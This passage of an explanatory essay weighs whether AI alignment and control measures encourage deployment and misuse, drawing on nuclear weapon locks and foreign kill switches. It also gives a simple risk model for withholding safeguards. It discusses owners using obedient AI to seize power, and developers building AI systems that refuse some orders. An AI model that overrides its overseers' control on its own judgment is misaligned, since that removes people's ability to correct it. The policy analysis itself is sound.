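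Their estimates were not very far apart. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought very advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic thought 8 to 16. RLHF was responsible for only part of either figure, so its effect was probably modest. A method that made AI reliable enough to work unsupervised could have a much larger effect.

### Who holds the off switch

The standard "what its designers or users want" is ambiguous when the designer is an American company and the user is a foreign army. A supplier may be more willing to sell an AI system abroad if it can limit what the system does or switch it off. But the buyer may be wary of that control, as Pakistan was when it suspected that American nuclear parts might contain a hidden kill switch.

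NATO allies accepted American control over the bombs at their bases partly because American law offered them no other way to have those weapons. AI customers may have alternatives. A government that fears being cut off in a crisis could run a less capable model on its own computers, where the foreign supplier could neither switch it off nor enforce safeguards. The fear of a foreign off switch therefore weakens the claim that control enables exports, and it may also drive buyers towards systems with less protection against misuse.

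### The person who gives the order

A permissive action link will unlock a weapon for a president who has decided to start a war, and an obedient AI system would carry out both its owner's harmful orders and good ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that deliberate misuse of a very powerful system requires alignment to have worked at least fairly well. A would-be dictator cannot seize power with an AI that ignores instructions. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches need not.

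Nielsen objects more broadly that controlling superintelligence would not make people safe from it, because the danger lies in its power, whoever wields it. He expects armed forces and intelligence agencies to adapt the techniques that companies now use to make chatbots polite. This expectation supports the prediction that owners would use obedient AI against rivals.

Obedient AI could be worse than a locked bomb in one respect. A nuclear order passes through pilots, American custodians and host governments, any of whom might refuse it. If AI systems took over the equivalent jobs and always obeyed, those chances to refuse would disappear. Developers could build the systems to refuse some orders, but then the owner would not have complete control, and someone would have to decide which orders the systems should refuse.

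### The case against withholding safeguards

Even if locks did encourage deployment, the same weapons without locks would have been more dangerous. Anyone who withholds a safeguard to keep owners afraid is betting that fear will stop them from deploying the system. If it doesn't, they will deploy a dangerous system without the safeguard.

Suppose that a safeguard divides the risk of each deployment by k but leads the owner to deploy m times as much. Without it, there is a probability q that the owner holds back completely. Withholding the safeguard gives a lower expected risk only if

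q > 1 − m/k

If a safeguard cuts the risk fivefold and deployment stays the same, withholding it is safer only if fear would stop the owner more than 80 percent of the time. If deployment triples, that threshold drops to 40 percent. If the safeguard only halves the risk and deployment triples, the total risk rises even if fear would never have stopped the owner. The case for withholding a safeguard is therefore strongest when it works poorly and owners trust it too much.

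Relying on fear to prevent deployment would have been unwise in 1962, because Kennedy released about 1,000 warheads before their locks were ready. If the locks had been withheld, most of those weapons would probably have stayed in Europe with less protection.

Another of Christiano's objections to slowing AI by leaving it less useful is that people would underestimate what it could do, and progress might come faster and more abruptly once they found out. He compares this strategy to opposing a simpler tax system in the hope that the public will come to hate taxes.

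Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to alignment even with rivals, as the United States shared information about its nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. Their reason is that no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Two of the three researchers recommend sharing even though they also warn, in *Misalignment or misuse?*, about what people might do with aligned AI.

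Critics of alignment work do not generally ask for unsafe AI either. Nielsen rejects that reading of his essay. He wants more effort to go into public institutions and defences outside the AI companies, although he admits he does not see a complete route to success. Dai would rather show decision-makers the problems they have missed, which could make them more cautious without making any system less safe. His plan works only if leaders hold back once they understand a danger, and some of his readers doubt they would.
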